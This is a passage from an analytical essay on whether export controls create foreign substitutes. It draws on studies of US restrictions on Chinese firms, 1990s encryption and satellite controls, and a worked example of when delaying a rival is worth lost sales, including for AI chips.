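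*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent applications in the technology fields that the United States restricted with those in other fields. In China, only American applicants significantly reduced their filings, by 12% to 40%. Companies usually file patents where they expect to sell, so the drop may show that American companies were giving up on the Chinese market, but it does not show that Chinese companies had caught up.

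Listed companies become smaller, even if they do more research. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) examined the accounts of 149 companies on the Entity List from 2012 to 2024. Their revenue was 58% lower and employment 33% lower than they would otherwise have been, although their solvency did not change significantly. The sample leaves out companies that went out of business or stopped publishing accounts, and some listed companies may have moved work to new, unlisted affiliates.

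The theory that export controls create substitutes by guaranteeing demand is weaker when the government restricts individual companies, because a company that has lost more than half its revenue can buy little from a new Chinese toolmaker. The theory works better when the government restricts one product across the whole country, because the buyers stay financially healthy and need a replacement. Albertson and colleagues did not study countrywide controls of this kind, which include most of the rules on AI chips.

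### Foreign products designed around American rules

The encryption controls of the 1990s provide some unusually direct evidence, because foreign companies said in their advertisements that the controls were a reason to buy from them. Hoffman and colleagues collected examples in 1999. Cybernetica of Estonia promised long keys and no back doors. JCP, a British company, called American export software "crippled". Baltimore Technologies sold WebSecure, which encrypted traffic from 40-bit American browsers with 128-bit keys. WebSecure would have had a much smaller market if American companies could have exported their full-strength browsers.

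The best-known beneficiary was Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. It entered internet banking by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. By 1998 it had 250 employees and half of the European market, according to the Commerce Department's outside advisers. Encryption brought in 10% or less of its revenue, so the control had helped a foreign company win customers for a much larger business that the US government had no wish to restrict.

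Brokat is one success story, and the growth of internet banking would have helped it anyway. The advertisements show what foreign sellers thought would persuade customers, but they don't show how many customers were persuaded. Hoffman and colleagues admitted that few people had tried to measure the rules' effect on the market. Still, a product made mainly to get round an American restriction is better evidence of cause and effect than a rise in foreign sales.

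Satellites are a similar example. In March 1999 Congress moved commercial communications satellites from the Commerce Department's list to the State Department's stricter munitions list, after accusations that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. The new rules applied to sales to allies as well as to China. Critics often said that the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing then fell from 83% to 50% in less than a decade. Another common figure is a fall from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005, but that period begins four years before the rules changed.

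The controls' contribution to the decline is disputed. Demand for satellites collapsed when the telecoms boom ended in the early 2000s, and European manufacturers had government support and were becoming more competitive anyway. The market was also very small. In a year with 20 orders, four contracts move a country's share by 20 percentage points.

The strongest evidence against the controls is again a product designed to avoid them. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space sold satellites that it advertised as free of restricted American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. American officials later found that these satellites contained some restricted components, and the company stopped offering them. The control had created demand for a substitute, but one less independent of American suppliers than it appeared. Congress allowed the government to relax the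 rules in 2013, though not for sales to China.

### When a delay is worth the market

Even if the critics are right that a control creates its own substitute, the control may still be worth having, because the target country goes without the product until the substitute arrives. That depends on how long the delay lasts, how valuable it is, and how much business American companies would otherwise have kept.

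In this example with invented numbers, American companies without a control earn $10 billion a year from selling a machine to another country, until that country's own version replaces it after 12 years. A control that blocks all these sales loses them $120 billion. The table shows how much each year of denial would have to be worth to the United States to offset that loss, ignoring interest.

| When the substitute arrives under the control | Value of each year of denial needed to break even |
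|---|---|
| After 3 years, because the control greatly speeds it up | $40 billion |
| After 6 years, because the control speeds it up | $20 billion |
| After 12 years, because the control makes no difference | $10 billion |
| After 15 years, because the loss of components slows it down | $8 billion |

The cost of the control varies by a factor of five with the speed of substitution, but whether that cost is too high depends on the security benefit, which none of the economic studies tried to estimate. The cost could also be higher. If the substitute arrives after six years and starts taking another $5 billion a year from American companies in other countries six years earlier than it would have without the control, the total loss rises to $150 billion and the break-even value to $25 billion.

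The benefit may not be the same every year. If denial is worth $50 billion in each of the first three years and nothing afterwards, the control gains $150 billion against a loss of $120 billion, even if the substitute arrives after only three years. Someone who expects the next few years of AI development to decide which country leads would see AI chips roughly this way. But if the main danger is a war in ten years, a control that leads to a good substitute in six could leave the other country better prepared, because it would no longer depend on a supplier that the United States could cut off.

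The argument that controls delay the other country is weaker when they deny it little in the first years. Between 2022 and 2024, Chinese chip factories bought more foreign tools than ever, while the government and Chinese toolmakers had clear warning that they would need their own. A control that starts with long notice and many exceptions gives the other country most of the incentive to find a substitute while it can still buy the product.

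Foreign toolmakers would have lost some of their Chinese sales even without the controls, because China already meant to replace them. The United States can't easily win back the rest by lifting the controls. YMTC started replacing American suppliers while it was still free to buy from them, and a company that has spent years replacing suppliers has little reason to switch back because a licence requirement has been removed.
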